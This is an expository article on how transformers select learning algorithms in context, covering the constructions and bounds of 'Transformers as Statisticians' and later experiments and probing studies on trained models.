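# Yu Bai's account of in-context algorithm selection in transformers

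## The question: how a model with fixed weights learns from its prompt

In-context algorithm selection is the ability of a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, to choose a learning algorithm based on the examples in its prompt. The transformer chooses among several standard algorithms without being told which to use, and its weights don't change. Bai, Chen and colleagues proved in *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) that a single transformer can do this, and they found matching behavior in small transformers they trained.

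The proof constructs weights that produce the behavior, which establishes that such weights exist. The experiments matter because the proof does not show that training finds them.

Yu Bai, Huan Wang and Caiming Xiong were then at Salesforce's AI research laboratory. Fan Chen was moving from Peking University to a PhD at MIT, and Song Mei was at UC Berkeley. The paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2023 and lists Bai, Chen and Mei as equal contributors. Bai, who has a PhD from Stanford, was still at Salesforce in January 2024. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (Arora, Bai and colleagues, 2025) lists a Yu Bai and a Song Mei among its contributors, which suggests that the two were working with OpenAI by August 2025. The "Y. Bai" on two papers in the reference list is a different person, Yuntao Bai of Anthropic.

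### The prompt as a dataset

A language model such as GPT-3 gets its weights from pretraining on a very large body of text. A user can then make it do a new task by putting examples in the prompt. If the prompt contains a few film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and then a review with no label, the model will usually produce the right label. Doing a new task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights, is called in-context learning (ICL). Only the network's internal activations change as it processes the text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the examples as temporary training data.

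In ordinary supervised learning, someone picks an algorithm and runs it on a dataset to obtain a predictor. In ICL, the whole dataset is the input to a network that already exists. Mei's slide deck *Transformers as Statisticians*, which shares the paper's title, gives an example of pretraining in which each training item is a dataset of 40 examples and the network was trained on 19.2 million such datasets. Slides on the paper from Stanford's CS/MS&E 331, also titled *Transformers as Statisticians*, describe the network as learning a regression algorithm, a procedure that turns a dataset into a rule for predicting y from x, rather than a regressor, which is one such rule. Bai made the same point in a talk for CSE DSI, a data science program at the University of Minnesota, saying that the usual picture of a neural network as a function from one input to one prediction does not fully explain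 what language models can do.

The theory replaces film reviews with numbers. A prompt holds N pairs (x, y) and one new x, and the model must predict the missing y. Each x is a list of d numbers. Each y is a single number, which can take any value in a regression task and is 0 or 1 in a classification task. All the pairs in one prompt come from the same random process, but the process changes from prompt to prompt. In the basic case

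y = ⟨w, x⟩ + noise,

where ⟨w, x⟩ means multiplying each entry of x by its own coefficient in w and adding up the results. Every prompt has a freshly drawn w. Weights that had memorized one w would be useless on the next prompt, so a network that predicts well across many prompts has to recover w, or something equivalent to it, from the examples.

Fitting a straight line is a good test for a transformer, even though it has little practical use, because statisticians know the best possible answer, as they don't for a task involving film reviews. A researcher can therefore compare the network's error with the theoretical minimum and with the error of each textbook method.

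### Attention layers and MLP layers

The network receives the prompt as a table of numbers with one column, or token, per example. Each example's column holds its x and y and some fixed entries: zeros that serve as scratch space, a one, and a flag that marks the column as a training example. The last column holds the new x, with a 0 in place of the missing y. After the final layer, that entry holds the prediction.

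Between input and output the transformer alternates two kinds of layer. An attention layer moves information between columns. It compares column i with every column j, turns each comparison into a weight, and adds to column i a weighted average of transformed copies of the others. In the version that Bai and colleagues use,

hᵢ ← hᵢ + Σₘ (1/N) Σⱼ σ(⟨Qₘhᵢ, Kₘhⱼ⟩) Vₘhⱼ,

where hᵢ is column i, the matrices Q, K and V are part of the network's weights, and σ(t) = max(t, 0) replaces negative numbers with zero. Each m is one attention "head", and a layer can run several heads side by side. An MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) works on each column separately:

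hᵢ ← hᵢ + W₂σ(W₁hᵢ).

In the proofs, any quantity that depends on the whole dataset, such as the average error of some candidate w, has to come from an attention layer, because only attention combines the columns. An MLP layer can only compute with numbers that a column already contains, for instance by comparing stored error scores. Both kinds of layer add to a column instead of overwriting it, so intermediate results remain available to later layers, and a stack of layers can carry out a procedure step by step.

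The architecture in the proofs differs from that of most language models in two ways. Standard attention uses the softmax function, which makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one. Bai and colleagues instead use σ(t)/N for technical convenience and argue that its weights behave similarly in typical cases. The proofs also let every column draw on every other column, while in a GPT-type model each column can draw only on earlier ones. Bai and colleagues say that many of their results extend to the GPT-type design, and their experiments cover both. The natural measures of a transformer's size here are its number of layers and number of heads. For scale, Mei lists GPT-3 at 96 layers with 96 heads in each.

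### The base algorithms

A base algorithm is one of the standard learning procedures that the transformer can run on the examples in its prompt. The simplest is least squares, which picks the w that minimizes the sum of squared gaps between ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ and yᵢ. If the labels are noisy and N is not much larger than d, least squares ends up fitting a good deal of the noise. Ridge regression counters this with a penalty on large coefficients. It minimizes

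(1/2N) Σᵢ (⟨w, xᵢ⟩ − yᵢ)² + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared coefficients and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0 this is least squares again (provided N is at least d). A large λ pulls all the coefficients toward zero.

Lasso instead penalizes the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. This sets many of them to exactly zero, which helps when only a few entries of x are relevant to y. If s of the d coefficients matter, Lasso's error beyond the unavoidable noise shrinks roughly in proportion to s log d / N, compared with d/N for least squares. Logistic regression is for labels that are 0 or 1. It passes ⟨w, x⟩ through the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) to get a probability that y is 1, and chooses the w that makes the labels in the dataset most probable.

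All of these minimize a convex function, which is shaped like a bowl and has no local minimum above its lowest point. Gradient descent therefore works on them. It starts at w = 0, computes which direction is downhill, takes a small step, and repeats. Lasso needs one extra operation per step because its penalty has a kink at zero. Repeating the same kind of small step suits a network made of stacked layers.

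A statistician still has to choose which algorithm to use, and which λ. One common way is a train-validation split, in which the statistician sets some examples aside, fits every candidate on the rest, and keeps the one that best predicts the examples set aside. This leaves less data for fitting. Another way is to test the data first, for example by checking whether every label is 0 or 1, and to choose a method based on the result. Mei's slides present these as the two strategies of working statisticians, and the paper's two mechanisms, post-ICL validation and pre-ICL testing, are transformer versions of them. The comparison to statisticians in the paper's title is limited to these strategies. Bai and colleagues remark that a statistician's toolkit also includes inference and uncertainty quantification, which they leave out.

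### Why one fixed algorithm is not enough

The benchmark is the Bayes risk, the lowest average error any predictor can reach when the data come from a known random process. It is above zero because the noise in the new y is unpredictable and a finite number of examples leaves some doubt about w.

For noisy linear data, ridge regression attains the Bayes risk if λ has the right value, and the value follows from a short calculation. Suppose that each coefficient in w comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d, and that the noise is normal with variance σ². Given the examples, the probability density of a candidate w is then proportional to e⁻ᴱ, where

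E = (1/2σ²) Σᵢ (⟨w, xᵢ⟩ − yᵢ)² + (d/2)‖w‖².

Multiplying E by σ²/N does not change which w minimizes it, and it turns E into the ridge formula with

λ = dσ²/N.

So the ridge solution with this λ is the most probable w. Because the distribution is normal, it is also the average w, and predicting with the average minimizes the expected squared error. As one would expect, the penalty gets stronger with more noise and weaker with more examples.

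Bai and colleagues work with d = 20 and two noise levels, σ = 0.1 and σ = 0.5. For N = 40 examples, the best penalty is 20 × 0.01 / 40 = 0.005 when σ = 0.1 and 20 × 0.25 / 40 = 0.125 when σ = 0.5, which is 25 times larger. A ridge regression that always uses 0.005 will fit the noise in the high-noise prompts, while one that always uses 0.125 will shrink the coefficients too much in the low-noise prompts. Any value in between is suboptimal for both.

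The prompt does not include σ, and the raw labels reveal little about it. ⟨w, x⟩ has a variance of about 1, so the labels have a variance of about 1.01 at the low noise level and 1.25 at the high one. With 40 examples and a new w each time, chance variation easily hides a gap of that size. The noise level can be estimated only after fitting the data, from how far the labels lie from the fitted values or how badly the fit predicts held-out examples.

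When the prompts come from a mixture, some with low noise and some with high, the predictor that attains the Bayes risk is a weighted blend of the two ridge regressions, with weights that depend on the examples in what Bai and colleagues call a "highly non-trivial" way. Any model that comes close to the Bayes risk must therefore give nearly the same answers as this blend. But it may compute them differently, and good predictions alone cannot show how a trained network computes its answers.

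The same problem arises in a simpler form when a model receives both regression and classification prompts. Least squares suits regression and logistic regression suits classification, but here the labels alone are enough to distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

### What earlier work had shown

The experimental setting comes from *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* by Garg, Tsipras and Liang (2022), who trained transformers from scratch on prompts of numerical examples. The networks predicted the values of unseen linear functions about as well as least squares does. Transformers trained on harder classes of function (sparse linear functions, small neural networks, decision trees) matched or beat algorithms designed for those classes. These results measure accuracy but don't show what the networks compute.

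In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) constructed weights with which a transformer carries out gradient descent or ridge regression on linear data. They then compared trained networks with these methods and found close agreement, though the best-matching method depended on the network's depth and the noise in the data. They also reported preliminary evidence that the later layers encoded the coefficients w, which they could partly read out. The change in best-matching method is already close to algorithm selection, but the near-optimal results held for one fixed noise level at a time. A network that sees only one noise level in pretraining can have the right ridge penalty λ built into its weights, so it doesn't need to select one from the prompt.

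Von Oswald and colleagues and Dai and colleagues also argued in 2022 that transformers learn in context by a form of gradient descent. Like Akyürek and colleagues, they dealt mainly with squared error, and according to Bai and colleagues none of the three groups gave a bound on the error after many steps. Without such a bound, the final answer could be far off, because each layer only approximates a step of gradient descent and passes its slightly wrong result to the next.

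The closest earlier work on selection is *Transformers as Algorithms* by Li, Ildiz and colleagues (2023). They treated ICL as learning an algorithm and bounded its error on new prompts using stability, which is roughly how little the output changes when one example in the prompt changes. In some of their experiments, a transformer also appeared to pick a suitable model class from the prompt, which they called in-context model selection. They offered hypotheses about why this happened but, according to Bai and colleagues, did not give a concrete mechanism, meaning a single set of weights that holds several algorithms and a way to choose between them based on the examples.

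## What the proofs establish: two ways to select an algorithm

To build their transformer, Bai and colleagues start with one that runs a single base algorithm by gradient descent, place several of these side by side, and add a few layers that turn the separate answers into one.

### Gradient descent in attention layers

Suppose that every column of the prompt's table stores a copy of the current coefficients w next to its own x and y. One step of gradient descent replaces w with

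w − (η/N) Σⱼ ℓ′(⟨w, xⱼ⟩, yⱼ) xⱼ,

where η is the step size and ℓ′ is the derivative of the loss on one example with respect to the prediction. An attention layer has the same shape. It adds to column i a sum over columns j, and each term is a number that depends on both columns times a vector from column j.

The matrix Q picks out w from column i, and K picks out xⱼ and yⱼ from column j, so that their inner product can combine ⟨w, xⱼ⟩ with yⱼ. The matrix V multiplies xⱼ by −η and puts the result in the slot that holds w. Since the layer adds to what is already there, the slot then holds the updated w.

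The remaining part is the derivative, which for half the squared error is the gap r = ⟨w, xⱼ⟩ − yⱼ. The gap can be negative, while σ (the ReLU function) never is, but two heads with opposite signs can represent it because r = σ(r) − σ(−r), so the step is exact. The derivative of the logistic loss is a curve, which a sum of ReLU functions can only approximate, with one head for each term. The number of heads for logistic regression therefore grows roughly as 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error in the prediction.

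The column with the new x has no label and must stay out of the sum. Its flag adds a large negative number to its score, and σ turns the resulting score into exactly zero. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so the construction does not carry over unchanged to standard attention. Bai and colleagues suggest that another approximation technique could extend their results to softmax, but don't prove it.

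A stack of such layers performs one gradient step per layer. If each layer's update to w is off by at most e, the error after T layers is at most T·e, provided that the loss is smooth and convex and η is not too large. Under these conditions, a gradient step never moves two points farther apart, so earlier errors do not grow and each layer adds at most e. On a non-convex loss, a step can move two points farther apart. If each step can double the distance, 20 layers could turn e into about a million times e, compared with 20 times e in the convex case. Bai and colleagues also construct gradient descent on two-layer neural networks, but there they prove only an error bound that grows exponentially with the number of layers.

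Ridge regression needs one more head, which subtracts ηλw at each step. A final layer with two heads multiplies w by the new x and writes down the prediction. No layer has more than three heads. Every step is exact, so the only error comes from stopping after finitely many steps, and for an error of at most ε the number of layers is

⌈2κ log(BₓB_w/(2ε))⌉ + 1, with κ = (β + λ)/(α + λ).

Here Bₓ bounds the length of x, B_w/2 bounds the length of the ridge solution, and α and β bound the curvature of the squared error in its flattest and steepest directions. The guarantee covers all datasets that satisfy these bounds, and only those.

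Because of the logarithm, each further decimal digit of accuracy requires the same number of layers, about 4.6κ. The general bound for Lasso is much worse, with a number of layers proportional to 1/ε. But κ can be large. For 40 examples with 20 normally distributed inputs, the curvature is between about 0.09 and 2.9, by a standard approximation for random matrices. With λ = 0.005, κ is about 32, and each digit takes nearly 150 layers. The networks that Bai and colleagues trained with ReLU attention have 12 layers, so they can't be running this construction to high accuracy.

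### Post-ICL validation

Post-ICL validation, the transformer's version of a train-validation split, needs an input that marks each example as training or validation. Training examples have the flag 1, validation examples have −1, and the new x has 0. An ordinary prompt has no such flags, and the proof does not cover a network that makes its own split.

The first layers fit K ridge regressions, with penalties λ₁, …, λ_K, to the training examples in parallel. Each regression has its own heads and its own storage space in the columns, so the number of heads and the size of the columns grow with K, while the depth depends on the slowest fit. After these layers, every column holds K predictions for its own x.

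The next attention layer computes the validation losses. For the k-th predictor fₖ, two heads produce the gap fₖ(xⱼ) − yⱼ as a score, as in a gradient step. The matrix V supplies the same gap, so the product is the squared error. The flags remove all columns outside the validation set, and averaging puts the loss Lₖ in every column.

A hard switch to the smallest loss is not possible here, because the answer would jump whenever two losses crossed, and the layers compute continuous functions. Bai and colleagues use a tolerance γ instead. Two MLP layers compute

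cₖ = Σₗ σ(Lₖ − Lₗ) and uₖ = σ(1 − cₖ/γ).

The number cₖ is the sum of the gaps between predictor k's loss and each lower loss. It is zero for the best predictor, so that predictor's uₖ is 1. A final attention layer takes the predictors in order and gives each one the weight uₖ, or whatever is left of a total weight of 1 if that is less. The output is the weighted average of the K predictions.

With γ = 0.05 and three predictors, the calculation looks like this:

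| Predictor | Validation loss Lₖ | cₖ | uₖ | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.15 + 0.18 = 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |

The second-best predictor gets 40% of the weight because it comes before the best one in the list. If the last two swap places, the best predictor gets all the weight. So "selection" in this construction can mean a blend that depends on the arbitrary order of the list. In their slides, Bai and colleagues simplify this to choosing the predictor with the smallest validation loss.

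The order does not affect the guarantee. A predictor gets weight only if its loss is within γ of the smallest. Because squared error is convex, the blend's loss is at most the weighted average of the predictors' losses, which is 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.22 = 0.232 in the example. A smaller γ brings the blend closer to a single predictor but requires larger entries in the network's weights.

This selection stage takes three layers regardless of K, although its MLP layers have about K² units because they compare every pair of losses. Proposition 10 in the paper by Bai and colleagues covers the stage for any K predictors. Theorem 11 joins the stage to the ridge construction, giving a transformer whose number of layers is proportional to log(1/ε) and whose number of heads is proportional to K. Its final coefficients lie within ε of a blend of ridge solutions whose validation losses are all close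 to the smallest.

The penalties are part of the weights, so the prompt can only select among those K values. If the right penalty isn't one of them, the guarantee is relative to the best of the K. The fits also use only the training examples, and the construction doesn't refit on all the data after choosing a penalty, as a statistician often would.

Bai and colleagues also use the same stage to choose between generalized linear models, in which the expected label is g(⟨w, x⟩) for some function g. Given K candidates for g, one of which is correct, the transformer's error exceeds the true model's by an amount of order d/N + √(log K / N).

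### How close validation comes to the Bayes risk

Theorem 12 applies post-ICL validation to the mixed-noise problem, where each prompt has one of K noise levels, chosen at random. The list of penalties contains the right one for each level. Bai and colleagues prove that the transformer comes close, at every noise level, to a predictor that is given the noise level. No predictor without that information can do better on average than the informed one, so the transformer also comes close to the best uninformed predictor on average.

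Validation has two costs. Setting aside V of the N examples leaves fewer for fitting, which adds an error of order V/N. Judging K fits on only V examples adds another of order √(log K / V), because the measured losses are themselves uncertain. A larger V raises the first cost and lowers the second. They balance when V is about N^(2/3) (log K)^(1/3), and both are then of order

(log K / N)^(1/3).

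This bound on the excess over the Bayes risk grows very slowly with the number of algorithms on the list, but it also shrinks slowly with the number of examples. Halving it takes eight times as many examples.

For K = 2 and N = 40, as in one of the experiments, V is about 10 examples and the expression is about 0.26, before any constants. The formal version of the theorem also has a factor that depends on the noise levels, which is about 4.6 for σ = 0.1 and σ = 0.5 and raises the figure to 1.2. The theorem defines error as half the squared error, so a predictor that always answers 0 has an error of only about 0.5 at the low noise level. The bound is therefore too loose to explain why trained networks do well with 40 examples. It is informative for large N, because if N and d grow in proportion, the Bayes risk stays roughly constant while the excess goes to zero.

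The predictor that attains the Bayes risk exactly works differently. It fits the K ridge regressions to all N examples, with no split, and gives the k-th one a weight proportional to

pₖ · σₖ^(d−N) · det(XᵀX + dσₖ²I)^(−1/2) · exp(−(‖y‖² − ⟨y, Xŵₖ⟩)/(2σₖ²)).

Here pₖ is the share of prompts with noise level σₖ, X is the matrix whose rows are the xᵢ, y is the list of labels, and ŵₖ is the k-th ridge solution. The exponential is larger when the fit is better, and it changes more sharply with the fit when the assumed noise is low. The power of σₖ and the determinant correct for the K noise levels making different datasets likely. A transformer that computed this predictor directly would have to approximate the determinant, which depends on all the inputs jointly.

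Validation requires only the average errors on the held-out examples, not the shares pₖ. Bai and colleagues consider it a promising way to get near-optimal predictions on other problems, because the formula for the exact Bayes predictor can change completely from one problem to the next, while the comparison of validation losses stays the same. They prove near-optimality only for the linear models above and leave the broader claim to future work.

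### Pre-ICL testing

In pre-ICL testing, the transformer computes a summary statistic of the examples and uses it to select which algorithm's answer to give, without comparing the algorithms' fits.

The main example is the choice between regression and classification, where the statistic is the share of labels equal to 0 or 1. The network gives each label a score that is 1 if the label is exactly 0 or 1, falls linearly to 0 within a small distance on either side, and is 0 everywhere else. The graph of this score has two narrow triangles, each built from three ReLU functions, so a single attention layer with six heads can compute the average score S over all labels exactly (Lemma 13).

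A second layer turns S into a weight for logistic regression, which is 2S − 1 if S is above 1/2 and 0 otherwise. Least squares gets the remaining weight. With 40 labels, one clearly non-binary label gives S = 39/40, so logistic regression gets a weight of 0.95 and least squares gets 0.05. Ten such labels give S = 3/4, so the two methods get 0.5 each. With 20 or more, least squares gets all the weight.

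The slides by Bai and colleagues describe running a test and then running the algorithm it selects. But in the detailed construction, both algorithms run on the whole dataset, and the test only sets the weights of their answers. No examples have to be held out, which is an advantage over validation.

Proposition 14 guarantees that if every label is 0 or 1, the transformer's output is within ε of the logistic regression prediction. If the labels come from a distribution that puts little probability near 0 and 1, the output is within ε of the least squares prediction, except with a probability that shrinks exponentially in N. Both guarantees require well-behaved data, as with ridge regression.

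The proofs do not cover the cases in between, which are plausible. For example, if the labels were counts of a rare event and three quarters of them were 0 or 1, the construction would average a probability from logistic regression with a least squares estimate of the count. Bai and colleagues call the choice between regression and classification a toy problem.

Their other test checks for linear correlation and allows the model to abstain. The network computes the average of yᵢxᵢ over the examples. If the entries of x are independent with variance 1, this average is a rough estimate of w, so its length indicates how strongly y depends on x. Three attention layers, each with at most two heads, compute the squared length and compare it with two thresholds.

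The full transformer returns a prediction and a second number that indicates whether to trust it. If the best linear predictor has length at least B and there are enough well-behaved examples, the prediction is the least squares prediction and the second number is 1. If the length is below B/10 (for inputs that vary equally in all directions), both outputs are 0. These statements hold with high probability, and there is no guarantee for lengths between B/10 and B. B is fixed in the weights, so the threshold for a strong enough signal does not depend on the prompt.

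Bai and colleagues state that their constructions of the base algorithms and of pre-ICL testing extend to GPT-type models, but they make no such statement about post-ICL validation.

### What the theory adds about pretraining

All these weights are written by hand. Theorem 15 connects them to pretraining. Take n prompts from the pretraining distribution, and among all transformers of a given size with bounded weights, take the one with the lowest average error on those prompts. On new prompts from the same distribution, its expected error exceeds the lowest error that any transformer in this class can reach by at most an amount of order

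√(T²(MD² + DD′)/n),

up to logarithmic factors. Here T is the number of layers, M the number of heads per layer, D the number of entries in a column and D′ the number of units in an MLP layer.

If the class of transformers is large enough, it contains the hand-written one, so the lowest error in the class is no higher than the hand-written transformer's. With enough pretraining prompts, the transformer in the class that fits them best therefore predicts nearly as well as post-ICL validation. Bai and colleagues use this argument to obtain a pretraining guarantee for the mixed-noise problem.

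This takes a large number of training prompts. For that problem, the additional error is of order √(K³d²/(σ⁴n)), where σ is the lowest noise level and n is the number of training prompts. The paper's training runs on two tasks used 300,000 steps with 128 prompts each, or 38.4 million prompts. With that n, K = 2, d = 20 and σ = 0.1, the expression is about 0.9, ignoring constants, which is again more than the error of always answering 0.

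The theorem also assumes that training has found the best fit. Training a transformer means minimizing a non-convex function, and the proof does not show that gradient-based training reaches the minimum. The theorem compares only errors, so it does not establish which procedure the network uses. A network could satisfy the bound by comparing validation losses, approximating the exact Bayes weights, or using some other procedure. Because the new prompts come from the pretraining distribution, the bound does not apply to kinds of task absent from pretraining.

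## What small trained models do: controlled experiments

Bai and colleagues trained small transformers on randomly generated prompts and compared the models' predictions with those of the base algorithms.

### One network for two tasks

Bai and colleagues' main network uses the ReLU attention from the proofs and has 12 layers with eight heads each. They trained it for 300,000 steps on prompts with d = 20 and tested it on 6,400 new prompts. All their runs together took about five days on eight GPUs.

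Networks trained on a single task matched the best base algorithm on four of five tasks: linear regression without noise, linear regression at σ = 0.1 and at σ = 0.5, and linear classification. Other networks were trained on an even mixture of tasks, with no task label in the prompt. One trained on mixed noise levels came close to the better ridge regression at both σ = 0.1 and σ = 0.5. Another, trained on regression and classification, came close to the best baseline on each. Networks trained on only one task of a pair did well on that task and worse on the other.

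Bai and colleagues repeated both experiments with a GPT-2-style network, which makes a prediction after every example. The network trained on the mixture of tasks nearly matched the best algorithm for each task at every prompt length up to 40 examples. At 20 examples, it did better on the two noise levels together than ridge regression with any single fixed penalty.

The noise result is the stronger evidence for selection, because the labels alone reveal whether a task is classification but not how noisy it is. Good scores on both tasks still don't show which procedure the network uses.

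The trained ReLU network can't be running post-ICL validation as the proof constructs it. That construction needs flags in the input, but the trained networks received only x and y. The ReLU network's attention also treats all columns alike, so the order of the examples doesn't affect its prediction, and it could set examples aside only on the basis of their content.

The fifth task was sparse regression, with 10 examples and only 3 of the 20 coefficients nonzero. With ordinary training, the network did no better than least squares, which does much worse than Lasso on this task. Bai and colleagues then added a second training loss, which rewarded the network for storing the true coefficients in its next-to-last layer, and trained for 2 million steps. This network beat least squares but matched Lasso only for some of the four penalties they tried.

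The paper proves that there are transformer weights that run Lasso, although the proof may require more layers than this network had. Garg and colleagues had already trained a GPT-2-type network that matched Lasso on a similar task, so some transformers can learn sparse regression. Still, a trained network can perform worse than an algorithm that transformers can represent, even when training includes a hint about the answer.

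### Functions outside the pretraining mixture

Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained a GPT-2-type network with 9.5 million parameters on about a billion prompts. One of their mixtures was half dense linear functions with 20 nonzero coefficients and half sparse ones with two. After 16 noise-free examples, the network was about as accurate on each class as a network trained on that class alone, so having to select between the classes barely reduced its accuracy.

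They then tested the same network on linear functions with other numbers of nonzero coefficients. Its predictions were nearly identical to the sparse-only network's on very sparse functions and to the dense-only network's on very dense ones. At around four nonzero coefficients, its predictions fell between those of the two networks.

This could mean that the network can combine the classes it has learned. Yadlowsky and colleagues tested this by training a network on straight lines and cosine waves, both functions of a single input. It predicted either kind well. On weighted sums of a line and a wave, its predictions were reasonable only when one of the two dominated, and erratic otherwise. The network also handled waves with fairly rare frequencies but failed on frequencies that were almost absent from training. The training waves had an average frequency of 1, and only about 100 prompts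 in a billion had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, tested what a model does with functions outside the classes it was trained on. They trained one GPT-2-type model on linear functions, quadratic functions and small neural networks together, and three others on one class each. They then tested the models on four new types of function: square-root, cubic, mixed linear and quadratic, and neural networks with a different activation function. On each type, the model trained on all three classes had about the same error as whichever single-class model did best. It used the best-fitting class from its training and did not learn a new one.

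An error pattern supports this reading. On unfamiliar functions, the error of the network trained only on linear functions rose sharply when the number of examples in the prompt, N, equaled the number of input dimensions, d = 20. Least squares has the same peak because at N = d it fits every example exactly, which often requires very large coefficients. Training did not reward this peak, so it is better evidence of the network's procedure than low error would be.

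Wang and colleagues also tested whether networks can handle unfamiliar labels. The correct label was an entry in a fixed list of word vectors. A linear function of x determined the entry, and a shift that changed from prompt to prompt moved the choice up or down the list. Networks trained on a wide range of shifts could use labels they had never seen. They failed when a quadratic function replaced the linear one, even though the right labels appeared among the examples. So a network's success with unfamiliar labels is weak evidence that it can learn an unfamiliar rule.

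### Evidence from internal activations

The experiments described so far compare outputs. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Grounding latent algorithm routing in transformer reasoning*, also looked inside the networks. They trained GPT-type models with 44 million to 612 million parameters on regression problems written out as text, with 32 examples and 24 inputs per prompt. The data came in three pairs of types: sparse or dense coefficients, noise with or without outliers, and one linear rule for all inputs or different rules for different regions. Number formats and separators varied at random, so the models could not use them to identify the type.

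Four algorithms cover these types. Ridge regression suits dense coefficients, noise without outliers, and a single rule for all inputs. Lasso suits sparse coefficients, and Huber regression limits the influence of outliers. Nearest-neighbor prediction, which uses the labels of the most similar examples, suits rules that vary across regions of the input space.

Zhang and Ma measured accuracy on a scale between two reference points. Ridge regression, the best single algorithm, had an average error of 0.239. An oracle that always applied the right algorithm for the type of data had an error of 0.150. The model with 306 million parameters had an error of 0.167, so it closed

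(0.239 − 0.167) / (0.239 − 0.150) = 80.9%

of the gap. The 44-million model closed only 5.6% and the 612-million model 86.5%.

Zhang and Ma identified a model's apparent algorithm on a prompt by running all four algorithms on the examples and taking the one whose answer was closest to the model's. This method always yields a single algorithm, even if the model did something else. Suppose ridge regression gives 1.0, Lasso gives 1.6, the other two are far off, and the model's answer is 1.4. The apparent algorithm is then Lasso, although a blend of one third ridge and two thirds Lasso would also give 1.4.

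The apparent algorithm of the 306-million model agreed well with the right one, with an F1 score (which penalizes both missed and false identifications) of 84.1 out of 100. The score was 94.8 in the quarter of prompts where one algorithm was most clearly the closest, and 66.3 in the quarter where the two closest algorithms were hardest to tell apart.

Zhang and Ma next trained linear classifiers, called probes, to predict the right algorithm from the model's activations. A probe's AUC is the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. In the 306-million-parameter model, the AUC peaked at 0.91 in the middle layers, which come before the layers where probes for the final answer peaked. The AUC was 0.51 when they shuffled the labels and 0.56 when the probe had to identify the text format. The activations therefore contain information about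 the right algorithm, but a probe can't show that the model uses it.

For this, they swapped activations between two prompts with the same format but different correct algorithms, such as a dense prompt and a sparse one. In the layer where the probe worked best, they replaced the part of the sparse prompt's activations that carried information about the algorithm with the corresponding part from the dense prompt, then let the model finish its computation. They counted only cases where the model did not already appear to be using the target algorithm.

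| Source of the activations | Changed to the intended algorithm | Changed to another algorithm | Answer quality kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with the intended algorithm | 73.8% | 9.7% | 96.7% |
| Random prompt | 18.7% | 21.5% | 92.8% |
| Prompt with the same algorithm as before | 13.2% | 10.6% | 97.4% |
| Prompt with a different, wrong algorithm | 24.5% | 39.8% | 91.9% |

The difference between the first row and the other three is good evidence that the swapped activations affect which algorithm the answer resembles. The high answer quality is harder to interpret, because after a successful swap the answer resembles that of the wrong algorithm for the prompt, so the error should rise noticeably. In Zhang and Ma's comparison of the fixed algorithms, using the wrong one of a pair adds about 0.13 to the error on average. A full change of algorithm in three quarters of the cases would add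 roughly 0.1, but the measured increase was 0.012. Many answers probably moved just far enough to be closer to the other algorithm's answer, without matching it.

As Zhang and Ma gradually made the coefficients sparser or added outliers, the 167-million model moved smoothly from ridge regression toward Lasso or Huber regression, respectively. They call the apparent algorithm a behavioral proxy, do not claim a discrete switch, and limit their conclusion to models trained on this benchmark. The result does not exclude a hard switch, because one that flips at slightly different points on different prompts could also look smooth on average.

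Mixing the types of data again mattered in training. When each batch no longer mixed them, the F1 score of the 167-million model fell from 77.6 to 68.3.

### Selection or Bayesian averaging

In a rival account, the network averages the predictions of different hypotheses using Bayes' rule. Each hypothesis's weight is proportional to its share of the pretraining distribution times the probability of the examples under that hypothesis. When one hypothesis has nearly all the weight, averaging looks the same as selection. The exact Bayes predictor for mixed noise levels is such an average, so the 2023 results also fit this account.

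In *In-Context Occam's Razor*, Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) tested in-context algorithm selection by training transformers on random symbol sequences in which the next symbol depended either on the last symbol (order 1) or on the last three (order 3). Order-3 rules can reproduce any order-1 rule, so the best order-3 rule always fits at least as well. Yet the transformers used order-1 statistics on order-1 sequences.

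Bayes' rule explains why. For V symbols and a long sequence of length T, the log-probability of the sequence under order s is approximately

(log-probability under the best-fitting rule) − (Vˢ(V − 1)/2) log T.

With three symbols, the coefficient of log T is 3 for order 1 and 27 for order 3. The more complex class has a larger penalty because it spreads its probability over many more possible sequences. It is favored only if it fits much better, as it does when the sequence is of order 3.

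Linear regression gave the same result. Half the training prompts used all d inputs (the complex class) and half used only the first d/2 (the simple class). Given between d/2 and d noise-free examples from the simple class, least squares on all the inputs and least squares on the first half both fit the examples perfectly, but the networks' predictions were much closer to those of the second. When Deora and colleagues trained only on the complex class, this preference disappeared. That fits Bayes' rule too, since a class that never occurs in pretraining has a prior probability of zero.

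However, validation would also usually favor the simpler class. With d = 20 and 15 examples, the simpler model could be fit to 10 examples and predict the other 5 exactly, while the full model would get them wrong. A preference for simple explanations therefore does not distinguish between the two accounts.

In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) checked the weights themselves. Each of their prompts lists values of a one-to-one function f on 16 symbols. In half the prompts f is arbitrary, and in the other half it swaps symbols in pairs, so that f(3) = 9 implies f(9) = 3. If a prompt gives f(3) = 9 and f(7) = 2, the odds slightly favor pair-swapping, at (16/15) × (15/13) ≈ 1.23, or a probability of 0.55. If the next question is f(9), the answer must be 3 under pair-swapping, while all 14 unused symbols are equally likely under an arbitrary function.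 The Bayesian probability of 3 is therefore 0.55 + 0.45/14 ≈ 0.58. If the answer is 3, the odds rise by a factor of 14, and the probability of pair-swapping becomes 0.95.

Running this calculation backward turns a network's output into an implied probability for each class. For a network with 2.8 million parameters, the implied probability differed from the exact one by 0.004 on average, and by 0.003 when the symbols changed their meaning in every prompt. The construction for post-ICL validation would not give such graded values, because it puts all the weight on the best candidate unless another is within a fixed tolerance.

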